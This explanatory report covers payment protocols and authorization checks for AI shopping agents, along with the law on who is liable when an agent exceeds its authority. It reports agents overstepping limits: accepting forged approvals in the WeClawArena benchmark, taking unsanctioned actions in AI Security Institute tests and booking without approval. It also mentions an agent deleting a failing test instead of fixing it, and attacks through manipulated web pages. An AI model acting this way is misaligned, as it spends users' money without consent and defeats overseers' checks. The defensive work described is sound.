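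AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign the open mandates with its own key on the user's behalf, once its trusted surface has obtained her consent. When the provider signs, merchants rely on its word that she agreed. The documentation's sample data for a purchase of trainers labels the signing key as the agent provider's.

### Two tickets for less than $1,000

AP2 has no condition that means "close to the stage". For goods, version 0.2 defines only a list of acceptable items with quantities and a list of allowed merchants. The agent therefore has to turn the owner's phrase into specific items before she signs. It might, for example, consult a seating plan, decide that Blocks A and B are close enough, and list tickets in either.

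When the sale opens, the box office offers two tickets in Block B at $460 each, plus a $48 booking fee for the order.

| | Fixed by the open mandates | Fixed by the checkout | Who compares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Two tickets in Block A or B | Two tickets in Block B | Box office |
| Seller | This box office only | This box office | Box office and credential provider |
| Total | At most $1,000 | $968 | Credential provider |

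The amount limit is in cents, so the price comparison is

$$0 \le 96{,}800 \le 100{,}000$$

If the box office charged a $45 fee per ticket instead, the total would be $1,010 and the credential provider would have to refuse. The goods must match exactly, so adding a $20 T-shirt would also make the purchase fail, even though the total would still be under $1,000.

The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50, and its example of a budget for repeated payments shows $1,000 as 1000.00. If one program wrote that budget in cents and another read it in dollars, the agent would have $100,000 to spend.

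Once every comparison succeeds, the agent can close the mandates. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the box office's checkout and another hash that links it to the open mandate it came from, so the agent can't use the owner's permission to pay for a different basket. The box office and the credential provider can still refuse the closed mandates, so closing them isn't a commit point in the previous section's sense.

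The checkout receipt records who issued it and when, whether the purchase succeeded, an order number and a hash of the closed Checkout Mandate. The payment receipt is similar, with a payment number and any confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. Neither has a field for the seats or the price, so the owner needs to keep the mandates as well as the receipts to show what she bought.

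### Using the same permission twice

A valid mandate is a risk if an agent or attacker can use it more than once. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this problem in an earlier version of AP2. They pointed out that agents retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, so an agent could accidentally submit the same mandate several times. An attacker could also copy a mandate from a debugging log. They argued that the specification did not require anyone to ensure that a mandate worked only once, or only with its intended merchant.

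Their remedy is a verifier that sits between agents and merchants and makes two checks. To check the context, it hashes the task, agent, merchant and permitted action together and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate. To enforce single use, it accepts the mandate's nonce, a unique value, only once. It looks up and records the nonce in one indivisible step, as the airline's gateway did with its budget.

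In simulations, Lan and colleagues' verifier stopped every attack they tried, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. Checking only nonces prevented attackers from reusing a mandate with the same merchant but let them redirect an unused one elsewhere. Checking only the context prevented redirection but allowed reuse with the same merchant. The full verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second, mostly to check signatures.

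The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline lacked the checks needed against these attacks. The overhead measurements are more informative, although the memory figure of about 12 megabytes comes from runs lasting only ten seconds. At the same rate, a verifier that stored nonces for a minute would need roughly six times as much, which is still modest.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, reports that this version adds defences against replay. But an agent could sign two different closed mandates under one open mandate. It might buy one pair of tickets for $968 and then another, spending $1,936 under a limit of $1,000. A check on nonces would miss this, because each closed mandate would have its own nonce.

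AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Credential providers and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to, so the protection depends heavily on the agent's own software. An agent that receives no receipt must keep waiting, as the airline does for Hotel A, and the concert may sell out in the meantime.

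For repeat purchases, a user can set a frequency and a total budget. Some company then has to keep a running total, as with the restaurant kitchen's shared balance. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has drafted a framework for "Intent Services" that would let merchants, card issuers and others consult a shared record of such instructions. It asked for comments by 30 September 2026.

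### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a standard way to prove what a user authorised. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, says that AP2 defines how users express and communicate their consent. Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that others can check.

It links the user to a cryptographic key, usually through her device, and records the limits she set and the powers she delegated. It also lets each company see only the parts it needs. When the ticket charge reaches the café owner's bank, for example, the bank could check her $1,000 limit without asking the agent's provider for its logs or seeing which concert she chose.

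Verifiable Intent overlaps considerably with AP2, whose mandates already have signatures and can hide details in the same way. The main difference is that Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2, so a bank could check the same kind of evidence for purchases made through other protocols. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls Verifiable Intent a "tamper-proof log", although a signature can only reveal changes to a record, not prevent them.

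### Whether the user wanted it, and who pays if she didn't

The café owner may wake up to find her agent has bought two single seats at opposite ends of Block B. She assumed the seats would be together, but nobody wrote that down. The purchase meets every condition, and both closed mandates are valid.

The conditions may also be wrong. The agent chose Blocks A and B after reading a seating plan, and a false plan on a dishonest website could have shown Block F next to the stage. An owner who doesn't know the venue might well approve "Block F". Aviv and colleagues conclude that a purchase with valid signatures may still not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't solve this problem either.

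AP2 limits how much such a mistake can cost, since the owner can't lose more than her ceiling on a single purchase. Its documentation leaves the payment networks to decide whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment processor should be accountable for the loss. The protocol's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps those networks develop their own liability rules. In a dispute, a card network could compare the Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint, but the specification doesn't cover dispute procedure. The general law on unauthorised deals, covered in a later section, also applies.

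American Express plans to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The agent must be registered and must have sent Amex the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible, and Amex may reject claims that depend on subjective words such as "best".

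"Close to the stage" would probably count as subjective, while "Block A or B" would not. But an agent that buys tickets in Block B has followed that instruction. If Amex recognises only departures from the recorded instruction as errors, its protection will be most useful for purchases that the earlier checks should have stopped.

### The FIDO Alliance and evidence of use

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on 28 April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance the same day, saying this would keep it independent of any one platform. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the alliance has set up a group to work on how users securely delegate actions to agents. The alliance's payments group will review and further develop both contributions, so what it publishes may differ from version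 0.2.

That work was still under way in September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. AP2 also leaves gaps for later versions or other standards to fill. For example, it doesn't specify how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, so the café owner's agent has no standard way to hand the ticket purchase to a specialist agent.

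There is little evidence that anyone uses AP2 for real purchases. In a paper published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no public deployment to examine, so they built their own. The protocol's sample agents use mock payment providers, which lets developers try them without moving money. Amex published its own framework for recording customers' instructions in October, but ABC Money reports that the framework has no live integrations yet.

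## What can make an approval invalid before the work is done?

The café owner approved the conditions for buying her concert tickets before she went to bed, but her agent might not use that approval for another eight hours. If the band postpones the concert overnight to a week when she is away, the signatures on her mandates will still be valid and the price will still be under $1,000. The box office won't be able to tell from the mandates that she no longer wants the tickets.

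An approval can fail in at least six ways.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The grant ends | The owner revokes her agent's mandate at noon, while the agent is preparing an order. |
| The policy or the facts change | The wholesaler fails a hygiene inspection after she approves an order from it. |
| Someone amends the terms | The invoice she approved for payment now shows a different bank account. |
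| A shared limit runs out | Another agent spends the rest of the month's coffee budget first. |
| The agent uses the approval twice | The agent gets no reply to a payment request, so it sends the request again and pays twice. |
| The action has effects nobody approved | The agent buys one trial bag of beans, and the wholesaler's site also starts a monthly subscription. |

Checking only at the start misses all of these changes, which is how the agent in the earlier example overspent on servers. Checking more often helps, but a change can still come just after a check. The last check therefore has to happen in the same step as the decision to act.

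### Checking against the current rules

In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) proposes that agents have no direct power to act on outside systems. Agents choose an action, and a central service determines whether it is still allowed. One of his test workflows adds a new vendor to a company's books, with separate checks of the vendor's legal identity and tax documents. If the company changes its tax standard while an agent is working, the procedure runs as follows.

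1. The agent starts from a snapshot, which records the versions of the policies, facts, tools and models it is using.
2. It does the work, which may take seconds or hours, and submits a proposal. The proposal names the task, the snapshot, the requested action, the evidence and everything the result depends on.
3. The service looks up the current version of each dependency and compares it with the version in the snapshot.
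4. The tax standard has changed, so the service rejects the tax check as stale and tells the agent what to update. The agent discards that attempt and reruns it under the new standard.
5. The legal check doesn't depend on the tax standard, so it goes on to the current verifier, which examines the proposal and its evidence.
6. If a proposal passes, the service records its acceptance, reserves a unique identifier for the action and puts the instruction in an outbox, all in one indivisible step.
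7. A separate program sends the instruction and stores the receipt.

The service rejects a stale proposal even if a rerun would produce the same answer, because finding that out would require the rerun. Database engineers call the general method optimistic concurrency control, in which programs work without locking the data they read, then check for conflicts before saving. Salas adds policies and AI models to the things that can conflict.

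An amendment that arrives after step 6 doesn't undo the action. Suppose the service accepts a payment at 10:00:00, the company bans such payments a second later, and the instruction leaves the outbox a second after that. The payment goes ahead because it met every rule in force when the service accepted it. Some cut-off like this is necessary because a new rule could always arrive between the check and the payment. The company can still try to cancel the payment, but cancelling is a new action that needs its own approval.

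This shortens the period of risk from the agent's whole working time to the delay in the outbox. A slow outbox removes this benefit, so a company that queues payments for Friday should run the check on Friday.

Salas tested the idea on prototypes he built. In the first test, a small language model, Phi-4, worked through two vendor workflows three times each. After the tax standard changed, the prototype reran only the tax check in all six runs. A simpler system without this selective tracking reached the same final result, but needed five and eight attempts per run on the two workflows, compared with four and six for the prototype.

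The second test used recorded proposals on a single computer. When every action had to go through the service, 18 approved commands produced 18 effects. When agents also held direct credentials for the outside system, they could bypass the approval procedure, and eight more effects occurred that did not appear in the service's records. A program that compared those records with the outside system's journal found all eight within about 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened.

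### One record for people and agents

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT, that applies similar checks to payments, whether a person or an agent starts them. The protocol is built around one versioned record of who may act for an organisation, for what purpose and within what limits.

In one example, Acme Corp's record lets its finance director, Jane, approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, though those above $25,000 need a second approver. It also lets her delegate a narrower power to a purchasing agent, which may pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A separate entry records what Jane granted the agent, but it doesn't prove that the grant is still in force. The protocol checks this in the current version of Acme's record whenever the agent tries to use the grant.

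When the agent proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, the system hashes the exact payment details, including the destination account, and checks the payment against the agent's limits and Acme's policies. It then reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance and issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes. Software at the payment system recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match and the other checks still hold, the software uses up the credential and sends the money.

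The reservation works like the kitchen's shared balance. If two $4,000 proposals arrive together when only $5,000 of the allowance remains, only one succeeds. The hash, like the one in the hotel's offer, ties the approval to specific details. If Jane approves a $60,000 transfer and someone then changes the supplier's bank account, her approval no longer applies.

Checking the live record for every small payment would be slow, so the protocol allows a signed copy of its status if the copy is recent enough:

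$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{copy}} \le \min(L_{\text{risk}}, L_{\text{policy}})$$

The left side is the copy's age. $L_{\text{risk}}$ is the maximum age allowed for a payment at this risk level, and $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the organisation's own limit. If the limits are ten and five minutes, a six-minute-old copy fails. Supporting facts, such as a sanctions check on the vendor, have separate age limits. Payments to new payees and other high-risk payments always require a live check.

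Salas's main design doesn't use cached authorisation, because a stale copy can authorise something the organisation has just forbidden. He allows it only for organisations that can't route every action through the central service. Blackburn and colleagues accept that risk for routine payments. With a five-minute limit, an agent could keep paying for almost five minutes after Jane revoked its grant. That is probably tolerable for a $3,800 payment to an established vendor, and Acme can choose a shorter limit.

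Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't prevent a properly authorised person from approving a fraudulent invoice. They are ChainIT executives describing their own product's design, and they report no tests of it.

### Effects nobody approved

A payment system can compare a payment with its approval because the instruction states nearly everything that will happen. Many commands also have effects they don't state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid" in a company's database. The agent sends the right command and the database reports success. But the database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, and it adds a notification that nobody approved.

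A stray notification may be harmless, but a trigger could equally well release goods to a customer. Their system, EffectMatch, therefore compares the approved changes, $A$, with all the lasting changes the command actually makes, $E$:

$$\begin{aligned} A &= \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \to \text{paid}\} \\ E &= A \text{ plus } \{\text{new notification for 4711}\} \end{aligned}$$

EffectMatch first ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If the company has since blocked the vendor, or another process has already used the approval, EffectMatch stops. Next, it confirms that it can observe or block every way the command could make a lasting change. It then runs the command inside a database transaction that it holds open, so it can still reverse the changes.

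If $E$ equals $A$, EffectMatch commits the transaction. Here they differ, so it reverses both changes and the invoice stays pending. It also saves the rejection, which prevents a later process from starting work that assumes the invoice was paid. If it can't confirm that it has detected every change, it marks the result as indeterminate and doesn't commit.

Many outside services offer no way to keep a change pending, so EffectMatch can only inspect the result afterwards and stop any work that depends on it. If the reply to a payment request goes missing, EffectMatch records the outcome as uncertain and doesn't retry automatically, but any payment that went through still stands.

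Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested EffectMatch on public benchmark tasks. For three database tasks and twelve business tasks, they worked out the approved result before each run, then introduced faults such as missing changes, altered values and extra changes.

- **Database tasks:** EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs. A rule that examined only the submitted commands accepted all of them, because the faults came from triggers and the commands looked normal.
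- **Business tasks:** EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong state. A baseline that cancelled a run whenever a tool reported an error committed all 117.
- **Correct runs:** EffectMatch accepted every one in both sets.

In a larger test on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch again committed no wrong results and kept all 618 correct runs, while the error-based baseline discarded 21 correct ones. The approved results came from earlier clean runs, so the test shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an ordinary check inside the transaction could catch the extra notification if it had the same approved result and could see every change, but both conditions are hard to meet.

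### Checking hand-offs and checking final changes

When several agents share a job, a mistake can spread before anyone tries to change a lasting record. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that inspects what one agent passes to the next. It compares each hand-off with an "anchor", a versioned file of the limits, approved parties and other rules that govern the job. In one simulated insurance claim, an agent passed on a payout of €1,310 when the policy allowed €810, and Maat stopped the work before that amount reached the payment agent.

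Mnemosyne lets agents pass one another anything and checks only the changes they propose to the shared record. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, give the example of a family's Thanksgiving plan in which the father lands in Boston and collects Grandma on his way home. His flight is late, so an AI agent reschedules the afternoon. The new plan reuses a driving time from before rush hour and leaves out Grandma's pickup. Mnemosyne checks the plan against the current state of the record and a declared set of constraints. It rejects the drive because it is impossible, and the missing pickup because a new plan can't silently drop an accepted obligation.

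Mnemosyne applies a similar rule to repairs. An agent that has to fix a failing software test might delete the test instead. Mnemosyne refuses a repair that removes the evidence of a problem unless a check confirms that the problem is gone.

Maat can act earlier, before other agents waste work building on a mistake. But a mistaken halt stops a job that was going well. Elina, who works at SynWe, the company behind Maat, ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows using Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of her paper reported better results in all six, but its scoring had often counted any early halt as a success. She then read all 94 halts and found that 35 were false alarms, including 17 of the 22 in the hospital workflow.

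The corrected figures depend heavily on how one counts the false alarms. Among paired trials in which Maat either let the work finish or stopped it over a verified defect, scores rose by 7.7 to 29.1 per cent in five workflows and barely changed in software development. If halts without a verified defect count as failed work, Maat did worse than no checking in four of the six workflows. Faults in the checks caused the false alarms. For example, Maat stopped four correct refusals of insurance claims because it compared a payout of zero with the amount due on a valid claim. Elina has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

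Chang and Geng, at Stanford, also tested their own system, Mnemosyne. In nine sets of safety tests, it blocked every targeted violation and still accepted valid changes. Most of the baselines were deliberately permissive, so a comparison with Temporal, a widely used program for running workflows, is more useful. Temporal with ordinary safeguards accepted one valid change and three harmful ones. With Mnemosyne's checks added, it accepted only the valid change. The comparison covered only four cases, and Chang and Geng note that developers could write such checks for Temporal themselves.

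Mnemosyne also processed 80 proposals from four sets of live language-model outputs, and none led to an invalid change. "Invalid" here means a breach of the declared constraints, so the result mainly shows that nothing bypassed the gate. Forty of the proposals were responses to a disruption in the middle of a job, and Mnemosyne rejected 16 of them.

### What the checks cost

The checks are fast. EffectMatch typically added about one millisecond to a business task, and about 15 milliseconds to a database operation when it also verified every route to a lasting change. Mnemosyne reduced throughput by 5.2 to 6.6 per cent.

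Reruns can cost far more. If relevant changes arrive at random, on average once every $\tau$ hours, the chance that a task lasting $T$ hours is out of date when it finishes is

$$1 - e^{-T/\tau}$$

If changes come once every four hours on average, a half-hour task goes stale about 12 per cent of the time and an eight-hour task about 86 per cent. The eight-hour task would need more than seven attempts on average. Salas suggests intermediate checkpoints and early notice of changes, so that an agent learns of a change before it has wasted the full eight hours.

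Repairing only the affected part also helps. Chang and Geng simulated a machine breakdown in six factory schedules. Their local repair changed about 7 operations on average, while recalculating the rest of the schedule changed about 60. But recalculation produced shorter schedules, so a factory with a tight deadline might prefer to recalculate.

Safe systems also have to wait. An agent that loses contact with Salas's service can keep working but can't act. EffectMatch locks the database tables it is checking, which may delay other programs that need them. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the software just after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded its decision, all 90 test runs stayed blocked until someone could reconcile them.

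The biggest drawback is probably having to state everything in advance. Salas's service can compare only recorded dependencies, so it will accept a stale tax check if nobody recorded that the check depends on the tax standard. EffectMatch needs the exact approved result. In one of its test tasks, a customer asks to cancel whatever hasn't shipped from an order containing a phone and a phone case. Someone, or a rule someone has written, must establish that the phone has already arrived, that the case costs 35, and that the refund must be split between the customer's original payment methods. This effort makes sense for a company that processes thousands of cancellations, but less for a café owner who wants two concert tickets.

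### Fixed rules and model judgement

None of these five systems uses a language model to make the final decision. Elina argues against doing so because a model's verdict is uncertain and the model may have the same failings as the agent it is judging. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same input, so an engineer who finds a mistake can reproduce it and correct it. Hidden text on a web page also can't make code treat £400 as less than £300. But fixed rules can still be wrong in predictable ways, as Maat's false alarms were.

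The main objection is that people express many of their limits in language that fixed rules can't apply. A shop might tell its agent to offer refunds only to customers who have had a genuinely bad experience. Code can cap each refund at £50, but a person or a language model has to read the complaint and decide whether the experience was bad. Elina accepts that Maat will pass a false statement that breaks none of its encoded rules.

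South and colleagues suggest translating such limits into a formal policy beforehand. This works when someone can list the cases, as with the seats "close to the stage", but nobody can list every complaint a customer might write.

A model's grasp of language doesn't help if the model lacks the relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol descriptions of 38 pairs of actions. In each pair, one action was clean and the other had a hidden effect, but the information available beforehand was the same for both. The model approved 8 of the 38 descriptions and held back 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and blocked 30 clean actions. A fixed rule or a human reviewer with the same information could not have told the two actions in a pair apart either.

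Using both kinds of check makes sense for the shop. The model can read the complaint and refuse a refund or refer it to a person, but it can't raise the £50 cap. A customer who tricks the model can get at most £50 per refund, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds in case the trick works more than once.

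## What happens when an agent acts beyond its authority?

Many agents have no hard cap like the shop's limit on refunds, or have one that covers only some of their actions. When one of these agents exceeds its authority, somebody has to work out whether its principal must honour the result.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark in which several people's agents have to finish a job together. Each agent works in its owner's files and can't see anyone else's. The 124 tasks cover bargaining, auctions, hotel bookings, software changes, clinical cases and trading. Each task has five versions, one without an attacker and four with different kinds of attack, which makes 620 scenarios.

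In the "governance" attacks, which test authority, an attacker might plant a forged approval, an out-of-date one, or consent from someone with no right to give it. Certain agents must refuse these. In the software tasks, a code owner's agent may approve changes only to files its owner controls and only for the current version of the change, so it must reject approvals that are out of date or from the wrong owner. In a hotel task, the traveller's agent may confirm a booking only with an approval number issued by the approver's agent during the same run.

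Of the four kinds of attack, governance attacks succeeded most often, in 400 of the 939 runs the researchers could score (43 per cent). Attacks that planted false evidence succeeded 36 per cent of the time, attempts to extract private information 27 per cent, and attempts to disrupt cooperation 18 per cent.

| Model | Governance attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed with no attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
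| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6 | 61.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.5 | 32.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.3 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0 | 21.0 |

Kimi K2 Thinking may have accepted bad authority fairly rarely partly because it finished so few tasks, since an agent that fails to book a room can't book one without approval. But Qwen3 32B finished about as few tasks and accepted bad authority far more often, so a low completion rate doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

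Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, sometimes failed. In one hotel task, an agent running on it refused to repeat a forged approval number and collected fresh consent from the travellers, but then submitted the booking with the approval field empty. The booking went through without the approval the agent needed. A booking system that rejected empty approval fields would have stopped it.

A language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each attack had succeeded. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same evidence, the governance rate was slightly higher, at 45 per cent, and it judged its own runs more harshly than GPT-5.2 had. Two of the researchers labelled 200 attack runs by hand, and their verdicts agreed reasonably well with both judges. The overall rate is therefore probably about right for these eight models under attack, though several are well behind the best models now available.

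Agents have also overstepped in tests of newer systems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files that were not public. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

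None of these findings shows how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. WeClawArena's figures come from runs in which someone had planted an attack, and most shopping agents don't encounter a forged approval with every purchase. The Institute's 8 per cent applies only to the runs it set up. The Medicare incident and the shelved release show that the problem isn't confined to weak models, but neither comes with a count of the times an agent stayed within its authority.

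Even if agents rarely exceeded their authority, there would be many disputes. According to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. More than a quarter of them have shopped with it, and the average purchase exceeds $200. If each of those 2.5 million shoppers made one purchase, and one purchase in a thousand went beyond what the user had allowed, 2,500 people would have grounds for a dispute.

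### Statutes on automated contracts

In most of the United States, a principal cannot disown an AI agent's purchase merely because no person agreed to it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one.

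Section 14 removes an objection, but section 9 determines who owes the money. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, which anyone may prove by any suitable evidence. Since the Act treats a program as a tool, an order that the café owner's software places is normally her order.

The Act has no rule for a tool that does more than its user wanted. It leaves the terms of the contract, and most questions about mistakes, to the general law. But Section 10 lets an individual escape some errors made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct them and she acts promptly to undo the deal. The section was written for someone who types 100 when she means 10. It's doubtful that it covers a person whose own software typed the 100, because the error then isn't obviously hers. A confirmation page would usually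 defeat the claim anyway, even if only her agent read it.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, addresses more directly who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The Model Law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

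A separate provision covers unexpected actions. The other side can't rely on an action if two things are true in the circumstances:

1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

The exception is narrow because both conditions have to hold. Suppose the café's agent orders one £4,000 espresso machine at the normal price. The owner is astonished, but the wholesaler has no particular reason to be suspicious, since cafés buy espresso machines. The owner would probably have to honour the order. If the agent ordered 400 machines for a café with six tables, and the wholesaler knew the café, the exception would be much more likely to apply.

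The first condition may also become harder to meet as people learn what agents do. Someone who deploys a language model knowing it sometimes buys the wrong thing can't easily claim that a wrong purchase was beyond reasonable expectation. The exact purchase may still have been unforeseeable, so a court would have to decide whether to consider that specific purchase or wrong purchases more generally.

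### Limits the other side can't see

Attribution rules identify whose act an order was. Agency law, applied by analogy, helps decide how far a private limit protects the principal. If the café owner's agent has ordered beans through her account every fortnight for a year and then orders £350 worth, £50 above its monthly limit, she may be bound, like the company in Lord Denning's example, because her account and her record of paying have led the wholesaler to expect such orders. The espresso machine is harder to decide. Nothing she did suggested that the agent bought machinery, but the wholesaler may reply that an account holder can buy anything in the shop.

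The result changes if the order carries a delegation token that states the £300 limit. The wholesaler can't reasonably believe the agent has authority to exceed a limit stated in the order itself. A principal therefore has good reason to put limits where the other side's software will read them, not only in her instructions to the agent.

*Watteau v Fenwick*, an English case from 1893, extended a principal's liability beyond apparent authority. Humble had sold his beerhouse to a firm of brewers but stayed on as manager, with his name still over the door and on the licence. The brewers told him to buy nothing for the business except bottled ales and mineral waters, but he bought cigars and Bovril on credit from Watteau, who believed Humble owned the place. When Watteau learned about the brewers, he sued them for the price and won. The court held that a principal is liable for anything within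 the authority that managers of that kind usually have, even if the principal has secretly limited that authority.

Lawyers have attacked the decision ever since. The brewers had conveyed nothing to Watteau that could have created apparent authority, because he didn't know they existed. He had relied only on Humble's credit, so the judgment gave him a second, richer debtor he had not bargained for. In *Sign-O-Lite Plastics v Metropolitan Life* (1990), the British Columbia Court of Appeal refused to follow the decision.

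Its defenders reply that the brewers chose to run a beerhouse through a man who looked like its owner, took the profits, and were better placed than a cigar salesman to prevent the misunderstanding. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* keeps a version of this idea. An undisclosed principal can't rely on secret instructions that reduce its agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have assumed the agent had if the principal had been disclosed.

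AI agents often reverse the facts of *Watteau*, where the seller could see the agent but not the principal. When software shops through the café's account without identifying itself, the wholesaler sees the principal and doesn't know there is an agent. The criticism of *Watteau* then has little force, since the wholesaler relied on the café's credit from the start. The case matters again when a purchasing service buys in its own name for clients it doesn't reveal. If the service's software exceeds one client's limit and the service goes bankrupt, the seller may seek payment from that client, citing *Watteau* as precedent.

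### A chatbot's promise and a trading program's mistake

Two cases come up in almost every discussion of AI and liability, and neither decides what its admirers tend to claim for it.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

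The customer won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information, which lawyers call negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract or that it had authority to change the fare rules. The tribunal is a small-claims body, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case is good evidence that a company will struggle to avoid responsibility for what its software tells customers. It provides much less guidance on an agent that closes a deal with another business, which may have its own software, lawyers and written terms.

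*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) was about completed trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran in Singapore, where B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the flow of market prices and nearly emptied the exchange of orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for such moments, and the program sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. The buyers were other customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

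Singapore's Court of Appeal held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing trades that the terms made irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program up to the time of the trades. He had expected the fallback price to be useful on rare occasions, but he hadn't known that buyers would be trading under a mistake, and he hadn't set out to exploit one. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing those prices, and he believed such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

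The majority's test relies on the fact that both sides' programs followed fixed rules. A programmer who writes "sell at 10 if there is no market data" has made a decision that a court can examine. But nobody at the company that trained a language model decided that it should accept a particular hotel's cancellation fee. A court could look instead at the person who wrote the agent's instructions, but she may have written only "get a good deal". Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply to such an agent because it doesn't require anyone to identify in advance whose state of mind matters. It is also close to the second condition in UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions.

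*Quoine* bears on a defence other than lack of authority, in which a principal accepts that the agent acted for her but argues that the bargain was so obviously mistaken that the other side shouldn't be able to keep it. Authority wasn't in dispute in that case either, because each program did what its operator had set it up to do.

### A user's permission and a website's permission

In all these disputes, the other side was willing to do business. But a website's operator may refuse to deal with agents at all, even if the customer has authorised one. The customer's authorisation lets the agent act for the customer, while permission to use the website comes from the operator.

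| | The website admits the agent | The website bars the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The user authorised the purchase** | An ordinary sale | The website may block the agent or claim a breach of its terms, but an order it accepts can still bind the user |
| **The user did not authorise it** | Admission adds nothing to the user's grant, although she may be bound by her own conduct | The user has a strong complaint, and the website may have one against the agent's provider |

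Amazon has tested the top right-hand case in court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claimed this broke the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

Amazon had a respectable precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon said that Perplexity had entered accounts covertly, created security risks and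 ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to protect advertising, which software doesn't look at, and said that people should be free to choose their own AI. According to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals, and Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law.

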